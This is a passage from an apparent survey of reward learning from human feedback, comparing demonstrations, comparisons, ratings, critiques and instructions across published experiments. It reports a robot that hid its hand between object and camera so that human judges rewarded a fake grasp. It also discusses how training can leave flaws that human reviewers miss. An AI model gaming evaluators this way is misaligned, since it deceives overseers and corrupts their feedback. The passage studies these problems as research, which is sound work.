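These are worst cases, and a learner that considered only moderate rewards would never choose −100 and 831. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward.

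Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They do prove that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small change in the person's behaviour can, for any dataset, make the squared error in the inferred reward more than half the largest possible. But the change has to affect exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

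Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters θ, always curves downwards by at least some amount c. This assumption is called strong log-concavity. Then

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[D(π* ‖ π̂)]

where θ̂ is the inferred reward, θ* the true one, and D the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour π* and the model π̂, averaged over the situations the person reaches. A better model therefore tightens the limit on the error. Since the error is squared, halving its limit requires a model with a quarter of the divergence. For Bradley–Terry comparisons with β = 1, c is p(1 − p) at the largest possible reward gap, so the guarantee is weak if some choices are nearly certain.

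Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular biases, but these bounds can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount rates of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is about 9, whereas a model that assumed completely random choices would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

The experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. Hong and colleagues collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then moved the learner's model of the players step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved, and small modelling errors never caused large mistakes.

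However, the only unknown was the horizontal position of the landing pad, and the theory assumes that a single reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems. Their negative results depend on many reward functions fitting equally well, so a small modelling error is most dangerous when the feedback also leaves the reward function highly ambiguous.

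### Each kind of feedback needs its own model

To interpret a demonstration, the learner needs to know how well the person plans and performs the task, what they expect to happen and which alternatives they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

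Suppose the tenant would prefer a friendly letter but only knows how to write a firm one. If the learner assumes that they could have written either and would write the one they prefer 80% of the time, it assigns an 80% probability to their wanting a firm letter. The demonstration provides no information about their preference, because they would have written a firm letter either way. A comparison avoids this particular mistake, because the learner has both of the letters the tenant saw.

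Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grids containing lava. The median regret was zero for every type of error they tested, so the robot often behaved just as well with the wrong choice set. But some errors had severe effects. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although the best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person therefore demonstrated a route through lava. The robot assumed the person had rejected the safer route, so it learned a badly wrong reward.

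Learning from preferences instead requires a model of the person's judgment. The learner has to know how the person's errors depend on the reward gap, but not whether the person could write either letter. Xing's example showed that unequal attention can make a Bradley–Terry learner rank two options in the wrong order. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that remains consistent if either the preference model or the reference policy (the language model used as a baseline in training) is correctly specified.

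A learner that learns from ratings has to model how people use the scale, because differences in strictness don't cancel out as they do in comparisons. Suppose letter A deserves a 7 and letter B a 6, but a strict grader who takes off two points grades every copy of A, and an accurate grader grades every copy of B. A learner that ignores the difference between graders will prefer B, however many grades it collects.

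Critiques carry the most varied information but require a model of language. An error-free critic who is silent 40% of the time ranks above the 80% comparison. With the cautious payoffs, the critique is worth 0.6 and the comparison 0. If the learner misreads one remark in five as naming the other letter, but assumes that it never misreads, the critique's average payoff falls to 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2 × 10) = −0.72. If the learner understands how accurate comparisons are, it still gets 0 from them, so the ranking reverses. A learner that knew how often it misread remarks would send nothing and also get 0.

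### Learning how the person answers

The learner could also infer its model of the person from data. A more accurate model can be very useful. Hong and colleagues cite work by Chan and colleagues in which a learner that knew the type of a person's irrationality inferred the reward better than it would have from an optimal expert. As with Bradley–Terry errors, a person's predictable mistakes can carry information about the reward.

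The learner can struggle to separate the person's goals from their mistakes. In the exponential choice formula, changing the sign of both β and the reward leaves every probability the same. A driver who usually takes the short road might prefer it and choose well, or might prefer the long road and reliably choose badly. More observations of the same choices cannot distinguish these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some simple combinations of reward and behavioural model fit the data but are badly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also cites a 2019 attempt by Rohin Shah and colleagues to learn the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, which ran into significant practical difficulties.

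The learner can tell the two explanations apart by giving people a known goal. If it asks the driver to arrive as quickly as possible and they take the short road, it can rule out the explanation that they reliably choose badly. The same method reveals serious over-trust with few questions. A user whose comparisons are 80% accurate has only about a 1% chance of answering 20 calibration questions correctly. Small errors are much harder to detect, since measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within one percentage point takes around 3,600 answers. This difficulty matters little in the letter example, because the average loss from acting on a 90%-accurate comparison is only 0.1.

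Calibration also assumes that people answer the same way when they pursue their own goals. A tenant may easily recognise the firmer of two letters when asked to, but be much less consistent about which one they want to send to their own landlord.

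## Which tasks each kind of feedback can cover

The calculations so far have assumed that people can give any kind of feedback the learner asks for. When we also consider how many tasks each kind can cover, a very informative kind can be less useful overall than a less informative one that people can give for almost any task.

Blackwell's framework can represent this limit. If the person can't answer, the learner hears "no answer" whatever the reward function, and an experiment with only one possible answer has no value. The overall value of feedback A is then its average over tasks:

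V(A) = Σ P(t) · V_t(A), summed over tasks t

P(t) is the chance that task t comes up. V_t(A) is the value of the feedback on that task, and it is zero if the person can't give that feedback.

Suppose a demonstration adds 0.40 to the learner's expected score on 30% of tasks, and a comparison adds 0.15 on 90% of tasks. The averages are:

Demonstrations: 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.120
Comparisons: 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135

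Comparisons are worth slightly more on average, although a demonstration is worth 2.7 times as much as a comparison on tasks where people can give both. Their average values would be equal if people could demonstrate 34% of tasks. A learner that can choose the kind of feedback for each task does better than with either kind alone. If people can compare results on every task they can demonstrate, the learner asks for demonstrations on 30% of tasks and comparisons on another 60%, for an average gain of 0.21.

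Neither demonstrations nor comparisons rank above the other in Blackwell's order, even if demonstrations rank higher on every task where people can give both. A single task that people can judge but not perform is enough to prevent demonstrations from ranking higher overall, because the learner gets only "no answer" from a demonstrator on that task, and no garbling of that can reproduce an informative comparison. Comparisons are therefore more useful for some decision about that task, while demonstrations are more useful for some decision about a task that people can perform.

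The calculation treats every task separately, but people often want similar things in different tasks. If an answer keeps at least 6% of its value on tasks where people can't give that kind of answer, demonstrations have the higher average, because each one is more valuable and there are more tasks where people can't give one.

The calculation also assumes that the learner can detect when feedback is unavailable. If a tenant who writes badly provides a letter anyway and the learner copies it, the learner can perform worse than it would with no demonstration.

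### What each kind of feedback requires

To demonstrate a task, a person needs the skill to perform it, and teaching a robot usually means performing it with the robot's body. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape as an example of one that is hard to control for a demonstration. Bıyık writes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that developers usually need hundreds of good demonstrations to adapt a general-purpose robot model to each new task. Experts typically provide them by remote control, which most people can't do well. People could perform the task with their own hands instead, but the learner must then work out the corresponding robot movements.

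To compare two results, a person only has to tell which is better, but whether they can depends on how the learner presents the results. Christiano and colleagues let raters mark a pair as impossible to compare, and left those pairs out of the training data. They found that longer clips of Atari games were often easier to compare because they gave more context. One of their systems trained with human feedback never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because the short clips were confusing.

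People can rate a single result without having another to compare it with, but they have to apply the same standard each time. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially in simulated robot tasks.

To write a critique, a person has to notice a fault and describe it in words that the learner understands. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well people and language models could find errors in written reasoning, and both found omissions the hardest to detect. Readers can find a contradiction or an invented fact in the text itself, but to spot an omission they have to know what should have been there. The tenant's remark that a letter "never asks for a date" points out an omission.

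### Judging instead of doing

Comparisons can cover more tasks than demonstrations because people can often recognise a good result that they couldn't produce. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes this as a core intuition behind collecting preferences for language models.

In the best-known example, Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip. The robot moved at random at first. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one closer to a backflip. The system learned from these choices through RLHF. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and repeat.

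The person giving feedback didn't have to control the robot's joints or define a backflip mathematically. But it was also possible to specify the task by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a reward function that its researchers wrote in two hours, which also produced a backflip, though a less elegant one. The researchers gave the feedback for the backflip themselves, so the example doesn't show that someone unfamiliar with the method would have done as well.

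The learner also has to be able to represent what people are judging. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports training the Hopper robot to do double backflips with 300 comparisons. This worked with a reward model that took the robot's earlier movements into account, but not with one that scored each moment separately, because that model couldn't count rotations.

Some evidence suggests that checking is also easier than doing for language models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve difficult mathematics problems and then check their own solutions step by step. On all but a few problems, each model's rate of correct checking was higher than its rate of correct steps. However, a model that called every step correct would have had equal rates, so a higher checking rate doesn't show that the models could find most of their mistakes.

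### Flaws that are hard to see

Judging a task is easier than doing it only if the judge can see whether it was done correctly. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera. This looked like a successful grasp to the people watching, so their comparisons rewarded the wrong behaviour. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

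In other tasks, judging the work may take as much skill as doing it. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) argues that deciding whether a step in a proof is valid, or whether a mathematical model is appropriate, takes essentially the same competence as doing the work. Checking may take even more skill, because a plausible error can be harder to catch than to avoid. The paper makes an exception for problems whose answers are easy to test.

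Training can also make judging harder, because it removes the flaws that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose 80% of flawed drafts have a visible flaw and the other 20% have a hidden one. When comparing a flawed draft with a sound one, a judge picks the sound draft 90% of the time if the flaw is visible and 50% if it is hidden, for an overall accuracy of 82%. If training then removes nine-tenths of the visible flaws and none of the hidden ones, accuracy falls to 61%, although the judge is as careful as before.

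*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) predicts a similar problem when AI systems do research that is hard to check, where the errors left after human review will resemble those that people miss. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found part of this pattern among language models. More capable models made fewer surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions, which other models catch most easily.

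Extra information doesn't always help the judge. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested tools for people checking AI-generated answers against documents. Explanations written by a language model made people faster, but they also led people to rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. The white lines in the robot experiment helped because they showed the judge something about the result itself, whereas an explanation may only make the result more persuasive.

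### Reaching the learner's own mistakes

A skilled person's demonstrations contain few serious mistakes. Under the choice model, a demonstration is evidence that each alternative was worse than what the person did, but it gives little information about which of two mistakes is worse. A person who compares or rates the learner's own attempts can directly judge the mistakes in them.

This advantage depends on when people give the feedback. Christiano and colleagues tested a version of their system that collected all its comparisons at the start of training. As training continued, the system reached situations that the early clips hadn't covered, and the learned reward captured only part of the true one. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. Lambert likewise says that preference data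 for a language model should come from that model or a closely related one, because models write differently.

Bıyık describes two ways to get information about a robot's mistakes without asking for comparisons. One is to learn from people's interventions, such as stopping a robot that is about to spill something. The other is to create artificial failures from demonstrations. The ReWiND method plays part of a video forwards and then backwards, so that a robot reaching for a cup then appears to drop it. The reward model learns to give the reversed part a falling score.

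People can also make their demonstrations broader on purpose. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked some participants to do a task on a grid of tiles and others to show someone how to do it. Those showing the task visited a greater variety of coloured tiles, whose value the learner didn't know (an entropy of 0.50, compared with 0.39 for those just doing the task). They also returned to tiles more often, an average of 1.38 times compared with 0.10. A learner that assumes the demonstrators were just doing the task could misread these detours as preferences.

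### Instructions and descriptions

Kinds of feedback also differ in how widely they apply to new cases. "Send this letter" tells the assistant what to do now, while "being polite matters more to me than being brief" can help with every later letter. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studies this difference using the example of a guide who helps tourists pick mushrooms.

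Mushrooms come in nine kinds, one for each combination of three colours and three textures. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2, while spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Red and solid are worth 0. Each patch contains three different kinds, and the tourist takes one mushroom. The guide sees only the first patch and can give one piece of advice. An instruction names a mushroom to take, and a description gives the value of one feature, such as "green is worth 2". If the mushroom in an instruction isn't in a later patch, the tourist picks at random.

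The usefulness of the advice depends on the number of patches H that the tourist will visit:

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

U_present is the expected reward in the first patch, and U_future is the average expected reward over all patches the tourist might visit later. Their weighted combination is again an average over tasks, with more weight on unseen tasks as H grows.

An instruction to take the best mushroom in the first patch gives an average reward of 1.75 there, the highest possible. But only a third of later patches have that mushroom, and the average reward across all later patches is just 0.44. The description "green is worth 2" helps in the 76% of patches with a green mushroom, and gives an average reward of about 1.28 in both the first patch and later ones. The instruction is therefore better for a single patch, but the description is better for two, where the instruction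 averages 1.09 per patch.

Sumers and colleagues then tested which kind of advice people would give. They recruited 119 people online to act as guides and kept the 99 who passed their checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, each visiting one, two or four patches, by choosing an instruction or a description from menus. The guides never saw how the tourists did. Across the 2,772 pieces of advice, guides mostly chose instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting two or four, in line with the calculation.

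The researchers also compared learners that took this advice literally with learners that used Bayes' rule to infer which feature values would have led a guide to give it. This inference requires an assumption about how many patches the guide had in mind. In the last column, the learner starts with the advice and continues by trial and error for 25 choices.

| How the learner interprets the advice | Average reward in new patches | Regret after 25 choices |
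|---|---|---|
| Gets no advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes the guide had one patch in mind | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes the guide had four patches in mind | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Infers the number of patches | 0.94 | 9.55 |
| Knows the number of patches | 0.93 | 9.42 |

Most of the improvement over the literal learner came from instructions. Treating an instruction as evidence about what the guide values, instead of only as an order, raised the average reward in new patches by 0.42. Applying the same method to descriptions lowered the reward by 0.07. Its model of the guide allowed for exaggeration, but the guides' descriptions were almost always true.

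The breadth of a lesson therefore depends partly on how the learner interprets it. Even the best average reward in new patches was about half of the 1.75 that a fully informed tourist would get. The experiment also made language unusually easy to interpret, since guides chose from fixed phrases and the learner knew what each one meant. A description applies only to cases that share its features, so even a perfect account of colours and textures wouldn't help with a mushroom whose value depends on its smell.

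### When a rule is hard to demonstrate

A learner who watches a demonstration has to infer the rule behind it. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) tested when stating the rule in words works better. In each pair of participants, the learner moved a character around a screen to collect shapes, some worth 1 point and others −1. Only the teacher could see the values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent a message or played the round again while the learner watched. At the end, the learner had to give the value of each of the eight kinds of shape.

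In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, language was more effective than demonstration, and its advantage grew with the complexity of the rule. In the fitted model, the odds of a correct answer were 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rule, which depended on one feature, and 3.6 times as high for the most complex rule. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer rules that were too simple.

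The second experiment, with 284 pairs, tested whether language worked because teachers could name the relevant features. Some teachers could see which objects were valuable but not their colour, shape or fill. They had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative", and their learners did much worse. Hiding the features had little effect on demonstrations, since teachers could still collect the valuable objects. In 75% of demonstrations, teachers simply got the highest possible score, so most did not add the kind of informative detours that Ho and colleagues observed.

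A person may therefore be able to demonstrate a preference without being able to explain it. The tenant might recognise a letter with the right tone, and even write one, but be unable to say what makes the tone right. Even a teacher who has the words may not say everything that matters. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers named the most valuable objects immediately but mentioned the worthless ones much later or never.

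These were human learners, who may infer rules from examples differently than machines do. But *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found a similar pattern with simulated teachers and learners. Demonstrations worked better on easy tasks, while language worked better on hard tasks and when the teacher was less competent.

### What developers collect

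Developers still collect human judgments for their language models, according to their own documents. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the work listed for paid workers is preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning. According to the summary, the company may also train on conversations that users report with thumbs and feedback buttons, and on synthetic data from other models.

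OpenAI's descriptions are less specific. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the 2025 system card for GPT-5, which mentions information that "users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". OpenAI's later summary for GPT-5.5 lists "human-generated text", which could include demonstrations, critiques and ordinary web pages.

Much of this practice is consistent with favoring feedback that covers a wide range of tasks. Workers can choose between answers they couldn't have written, and adversarial testers can find mistakes that no demonstration would contain. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cover whatever people ask the model to do. Anthropic says it trains its models towards the values described in a written constitution. Like a description of mushroom features, a statement of values can apply to cases its writers didn't foresee.

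Cost is another likely reason, since human preference data costs far more than synthetic data. The documents don't include how much of each kind of data the developers used or why they chose it, so readers can't separate the two explanations. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment of 80 public training summaries by the Irish research group AIAL, found many of them vague or incomplete. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown.

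Lambert also says that early developers relied heavily on people to write example answers, whereas human data other than preferences now consists mainly of prompts and tasks at the limit of what models can do. Prompts widen the range of tasks that training covers, even if a model writes the answers. The shift towards harder tasks suggests that general workers' judgments no longer cover everything developers need. If only people who can do these tasks can judge the answers, developers have to hire experts even to collect comparisons.

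Breadth does not fully explain which kind of feedback roboticists use. Bıyık says that large sets of expert demonstrations are still the standard way to adapt robot models to new tasks, although far more people can give comparisons. Each comparison provides so little information that a robot may need many more rounds of feedback, which can be as impractical for everyday users as giving demonstrations.

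## Experiments with simulated teachers

Researchers rarely know what reward function a real person has in mind, so they can't directly check whether a robot has learned it. In a simulation, they choose a true reward function and hide it from the learner. A program then answers the learner's questions as a simulated person would. For a comparison, the program might calculate the reward of each option and choose between them using Bradley–Terry probabilities. For a demonstration, it might run a policy trained on the true reward. The learner infers a reward function and acts on it, and the researchers measure the learner's regret or remaining uncertainty.

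These experiments can test whether a criterion such as information gain leads to low regret when people answer as the model assumes. They can't show whether people do answer that way, or how long they would take. A simulated teacher can also give every kind of feedback on every task, so the experiments don't account for kinds of feedback that people can give only on some tasks.

### A teacher who never makes mistakes

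Jeon and colleagues let a learner choose between demonstrations and comparisons in grids of 25 by 25 squares. The reward was a weighted sum of each square's red, green and blue values. The learner asked ten questions in four training grids, and the researchers measured its regret in four other grids. They averaged the results over 50 true reward functions.

These runs used a simpler rule for choosing feedback than the information gain that Jeon and colleagues propose. The teacher made no mistakes, so each answer ruled out every reward function that contradicted it. The learner chose the question that would leave the fewest reward functions. It used the average number left for demonstrations and the worst case for comparisons, which slightly favoured demonstrations.

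The learner did best by asking for demonstrations early and comparisons later. With both available, it reached lower regret than with demonstrations alone and needed fewer questions than with comparisons alone.

A small example shows why the best choice of feedback changes. Suppose 1,000 reward functions are possible, and each of 20 paths is the best one under 50 of them. A perfect demonstration leaves 50 candidates and provides 4.3 bits of information, while a comparison leaves 500 at best and provides at most 1 bit. If the remaining 50 candidates agree on the best path between every start and goal in the training grids, further demonstrations there add no information. A comparison of two worse paths can still cut the 50 to 25, which is useful if the candidates disagree about the best path in a new grid.

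### Estimating how reliable the teacher is

Ghosal and colleagues simulated teachers who make mistakes. They used 10 by 10 grids with squares in four colours and a goal in one corner. The reward depended on the colours the agent landed on. The learner considered 1,000 candidate reward functions and received five demonstrations, five comparisons or five stops. For a stop, the teacher saw a planned path and chose where to end it.

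One learner always assumed a rationality coefficient β of 1, another first estimated β from 20 answers given under four known reward functions, and a third knew the true β. Ghosal and colleagues scaled regret so that 0 means doing as well as with the true reward and 1 means doing no better than random behaviour.

When the teacher was very noisy, the learner that estimated β had much lower regret than the one that fixed it at 1, and did about as well as the one given the true value. When the teacher was more reliable than the default of 1 implied, fixing β at 1 raised regret only slightly. It also made the inferred reward less accurate, but this rarely changed the learner's behaviour.

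This asymmetry arises partly because a learner that overestimates β can almost rule out the true reward after a single mistake by the teacher. If the teacher picks an option whose reward is 1 below the best, the learner assigns that choice a probability of at most exp(−β) under the true reward. This limit is 37% if the learner assumes a β of 1, but only 0.005% if it assumes 10.

Ghosal and colleagues also try to prove that, with a perfect teacher, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes, but the proof fails. Suppose the true rewards of two letters are 1 and 0, so a perfect teacher picks the first. With β = 1, the true rewards give that choice a probability of 73%, but rewards of 2 and 0 give it 88%. The evidence that underestimating β is fairly safe therefore comes from the simulations.

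Estimating β also helped with some teachers who made systematic mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues simulated teachers who were short-sighted, who paid attention mainly to the most intense moments, or who were too optimistic about chance events. For a teacher with both of the first two biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with an estimated β, and 0.05 for a learner given the exact biases. Estimating β made no difference for optimistic teachers, because the best-fitting value varied between reward functions and an estimate made under known rewards did not carry over to the unknown one.

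### When comparisons provide more information

Ghosal and colleagues then calculated the information gain from the best question of each kind, using the same β for all. Demonstrations were most informative when β was high, but comparisons were more informative when it was low. The Fisher information of well-chosen pairs follows the same pattern.

They explain the crossover with a toy problem. To illustrate it with letters, suppose a user cares about one of ten features, such as firmness or length, and wants either a lot of it or very little. The learner has 20 candidate reward functions, one for each combination of feature and direction. Each feature has two extreme letters and eight moderate ones. For the feature the user cares about, the extreme letters have rewards of 1 and −1, and the moderate ones have rewards of 0.5 or −0.5. All other letters have a reward of 0.1.

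A demonstration is a choice among all 100 letters. A comparison offers the two extreme letters for one feature. Starting from an even prior, they provide this much information:

| β | Demonstration (bits) | Comparison (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Perfect choice | 4.32 | 0.10 |

The two kinds of feedback are equally informative when β is about 1.6. Below that, the comparison is better because the user often demonstrates a letter that has little to do with what they want, while the comparison limits them to the two most revealing options. Above it, the demonstration is better because it can show which feature matters, while the comparison has only a one-in-ten chance of being about the right one.

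If only one feature could matter, the comparison would be better than the demonstration at every β and would rank above it in Blackwell's order. An extreme letter would be as strong a hint as the comparison's answer, and a moderate letter would be a weaker hint, so the learner could simulate the demonstration by sometimes adding noise to the comparison's answer.

### Choosing questions and interpreting answers

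A learner that chooses its own questions uses β both to predict which kind of feedback will be informative and to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues tested the two uses separately by giving the learner the right β for one and a wrong β for the other.

In one test, the true β was 10 for comparisons, 1 for stops and 0.1 for demonstrations, while the default was the same for all three. Using the right values mattered most when choosing questions, because those values led the learner to choose comparisons. In another test, demonstrations were the most reliable, with a β of 1, and the default was 10. The learner mostly chose demonstrations even with the wrong value, so the harm came mainly from overestimating their reliability.

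Seven people then gave feedback in the same kind of grid. Each was told which reward function to pursue and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. For demonstrations, they steered a marker with arrow keys at six steps a second, and it kept sliding if they pressed nothing. For comparisons, they had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

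Estimating β from a person's answers under the other four reward functions lowered regret when the learner used demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when it chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone, which people answered almost perfectly. The study shows that the method can cope with real mistakes, but not that people are generally better at comparing, because Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made demonstrating hard and comparing easy.

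These results weaken the case for the common rule of starting with demonstrations and then fine-tuning with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues found support for that rule using a teacher who never made mistakes, the case where demonstrations are most informative. If the teacher demonstrates poorly, a learner may do better to ask for comparisons from the start.

### Six kinds of feedback for simulated robots

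Metz and colleagues tested larger problems in ten environments, including simulated walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. They generated 10,000 pieces of feedback of each kind, trained a neural network to predict the reward from one kind at a time, and trained an agent on the predicted reward.

| Kind of feedback | What the program provided |
|---|---|
| Rating | A grade from 1 to 10 for a clip of up to 50 steps |
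| Comparison | The better of two clips |
| Demonstration | A clip of a trained expert |
| Correction | An expert's improved version of a clip |
| Description | The average reward of a group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups |

With error-free feedback, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally led to the best agents, though demonstrations were best for a swimming robot. In many environments, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons. Some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts in three environments, but agents for the swimming robot and a four-legged robot did much worse than agents trained with the true reward.

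The success of descriptions is little evidence of what people could provide. The 10,000 clips had 50 steps each, so each of the 10,000 groups covers about 50 moments, and the program reported each group's average reward exactly. This is close to giving the learner the reward function itself. A person would have to assign a numerical reward to a particular combination of joint angles and motor forces, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such feedback would be challenging.

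The test also put demonstrations at a disadvantage, because the network learned only that each demonstration was better than random behaviour. This left out most of the comparisons that a demonstration implies under the choice model.

Metz and colleagues then added noise to the feedback. The rewards learned from descriptions stayed closest to the true reward, while those learned from ratings and comparisons got worse more quickly. But the same noise level doesn't represent the same degree of human carelessness for every type of feedback. Noise in the comparisons flipped some answers, mostly between similar clips, while noise in the demonstrations altered the recorded positions and movements rather than simulating a less skilled demonstrator.

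Reducing the amount of feedback hurt comparisons relatively little, but it hurt ratings and descriptions more. Metz and colleagues drew the smaller samples from the full set without recalculating the grades or the groups, and they warn that this may make the test unfair to ratings and descriptions.

### Learning from several kinds at once

Metz and colleagues combined the six kinds of feedback by averaging the rewards that the separate networks predicted. For a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single kind. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse.

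Baur and colleagues instead fit one reward function to all the feedback, using a separate likelihood for each kind. They tested comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops in three grids and three control tasks. In one set of runs, they fixed the amount of each kind. The grids used 64 comparisons, 1 demonstration, 64 ratings and 256 stops, and the combined learner got all 385. In another set, every learner got 64 pieces of feedback in total, or 256 for Lunar Lander, and an automatic search divided that total among the kinds.

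A score of 100 in the table means doing as well as an agent trained on the true reward, and 0 means random behaviour.

| Task | Best single kind, fixed amounts | All four, fixed amounts | Best single kind, equal total | Best pair, equal total | All four, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84 | 100 | 62 | 99 | 62 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95 | 100 | 70 | 88 | 53 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 95 | 75 | 76 | 46 |
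| Acrobot (double pendulum) | 99.7 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lunar Lander | 116 | 94 | 116 | 101 | 112 |

When the amount of each kind of feedback was fixed, the learner that combined all four kinds did best in the three grids, but it also had more feedback in total. When the totals were equal, it did no better than the best single kind in the cliff grid and much worse in the other two. Combining kinds also helped little in the control tasks, partly because several learners already scored close to 100.

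Demonstrations and ratings gave the clearest sign that kinds of feedback complement each other. Together they scored 99 in the cliff grid, while neither scored more than 62 alone with the same total amount of feedback. A demonstration shows a good route, and ratings cover places where the expert never goes. However, this pair was picked as the best of six after seeing the results, which exaggerates the benefit, and many of the grid scores have standard errors of around 10 points.

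Baur and colleagues also tested what happens when the learner overestimates the reliability of one kind of feedback. With fixed amounts of each kind, the combined learner kept at least 90% of its score when comparisons, ratings or stops were much less reliable than it assumed. When demonstrations were the unreliable kind, it kept only 38% in the cliff grid and 50% in the sparse one. Each learner in these grids had a single demonstration, so one bad example outweighed hundreds of other answers. The learner had assumed a β of 10 for demonstrations when the true value was 0.1, the kind of overestimate Ghosal and colleagues warn about.

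*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* presents LEOPARD, a method that also learns from different kinds of feedback together. It avoids summing over all possible behaviours by treating a demonstration as better than everything the agent has tried so far. It can also use rankings of the demonstrations, as well as demonstrations of bad behaviour, which it treats as worse than the agent's attempts.

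The experiments used four simulated tasks with 16 random seeds each. One baseline used the usual method of learning a reward from demonstrations and then fine-tuning it with preferences. The other, AILP, combined preferences with a form of imitation learning. When demonstrations and preferences were both limited, LEOPARD outperformed both baselines by a significant margin, and combining kinds of feedback often worked better than using only one.

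This doesn't prove that learning from both kinds together is better than learning from them in sequence. Even with demonstrations alone, LEOPARD generally did better than the baselines, so some of its advantage may come from how it handles demonstrations. The researchers also chose the amounts of feedback so that LEOPARD would perform moderately well with one kind, which may have been too little for methods that need more data.

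### What information gain predicts

Information gain predicts the two main findings about when to ask for which kind of feedback. Comparisons become more informative than perfect demonstrations once the remaining candidates agree on the best behaviour, and they can be more informative from the start if the demonstrator is unreliable. The evidence that information gain leads to better learning comes from the runs in which the learner chose its own questions, where using the right β to calculate information gain led to lower regret. The crossover from demonstrations to comparisons that Ghosal and colleagues report can't be evidence for this, because it is itself a calculation of information gain.

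Those runs compared information gain under different values of β but didn't compare it with a rule that aims directly at low regret. On the related question of when a learner has enough feedback, Larian, Belsare and colleagues found in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards* that a regret-based rule was more reliable than one based on entropy.

A learned reward can also be accurate without being useful. Metz and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how closely a learned reward matched the true one and how well the agent performed. The agent for the four-legged robot did poorly even though its learned reward closely matched the true one, while agents for a humanoid robot came close to the expert's performance with rewards that matched much less well.

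Other results depend on the learning algorithm. In the cliff grid, Baur and colleagues' learner scored 80 with one demonstration but 45 with more demonstrations in the equal-total runs. By Good's theorem, free extra feedback can't lower the expected payoff of a learner that updates correctly, so the drop must come from the approximate learning method, its tuning or chance. With the same 64 ratings, the learner scored 41 in one set of runs and 62 in the other, which shows how much tuning and chance can change the score.

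Whether combining feedback helps also depends on how the learner combines it. When Baur and colleagues averaged separately trained rewards, much as Metz and colleagues had done, the learner scored 55 in the cliff grid and 47 in the trap grid. It scored 100 and 95 when they fitted one reward to all the feedback. Separate rewards can have different scales, and averaging them loses information about how strongly each answer supports each candidate.

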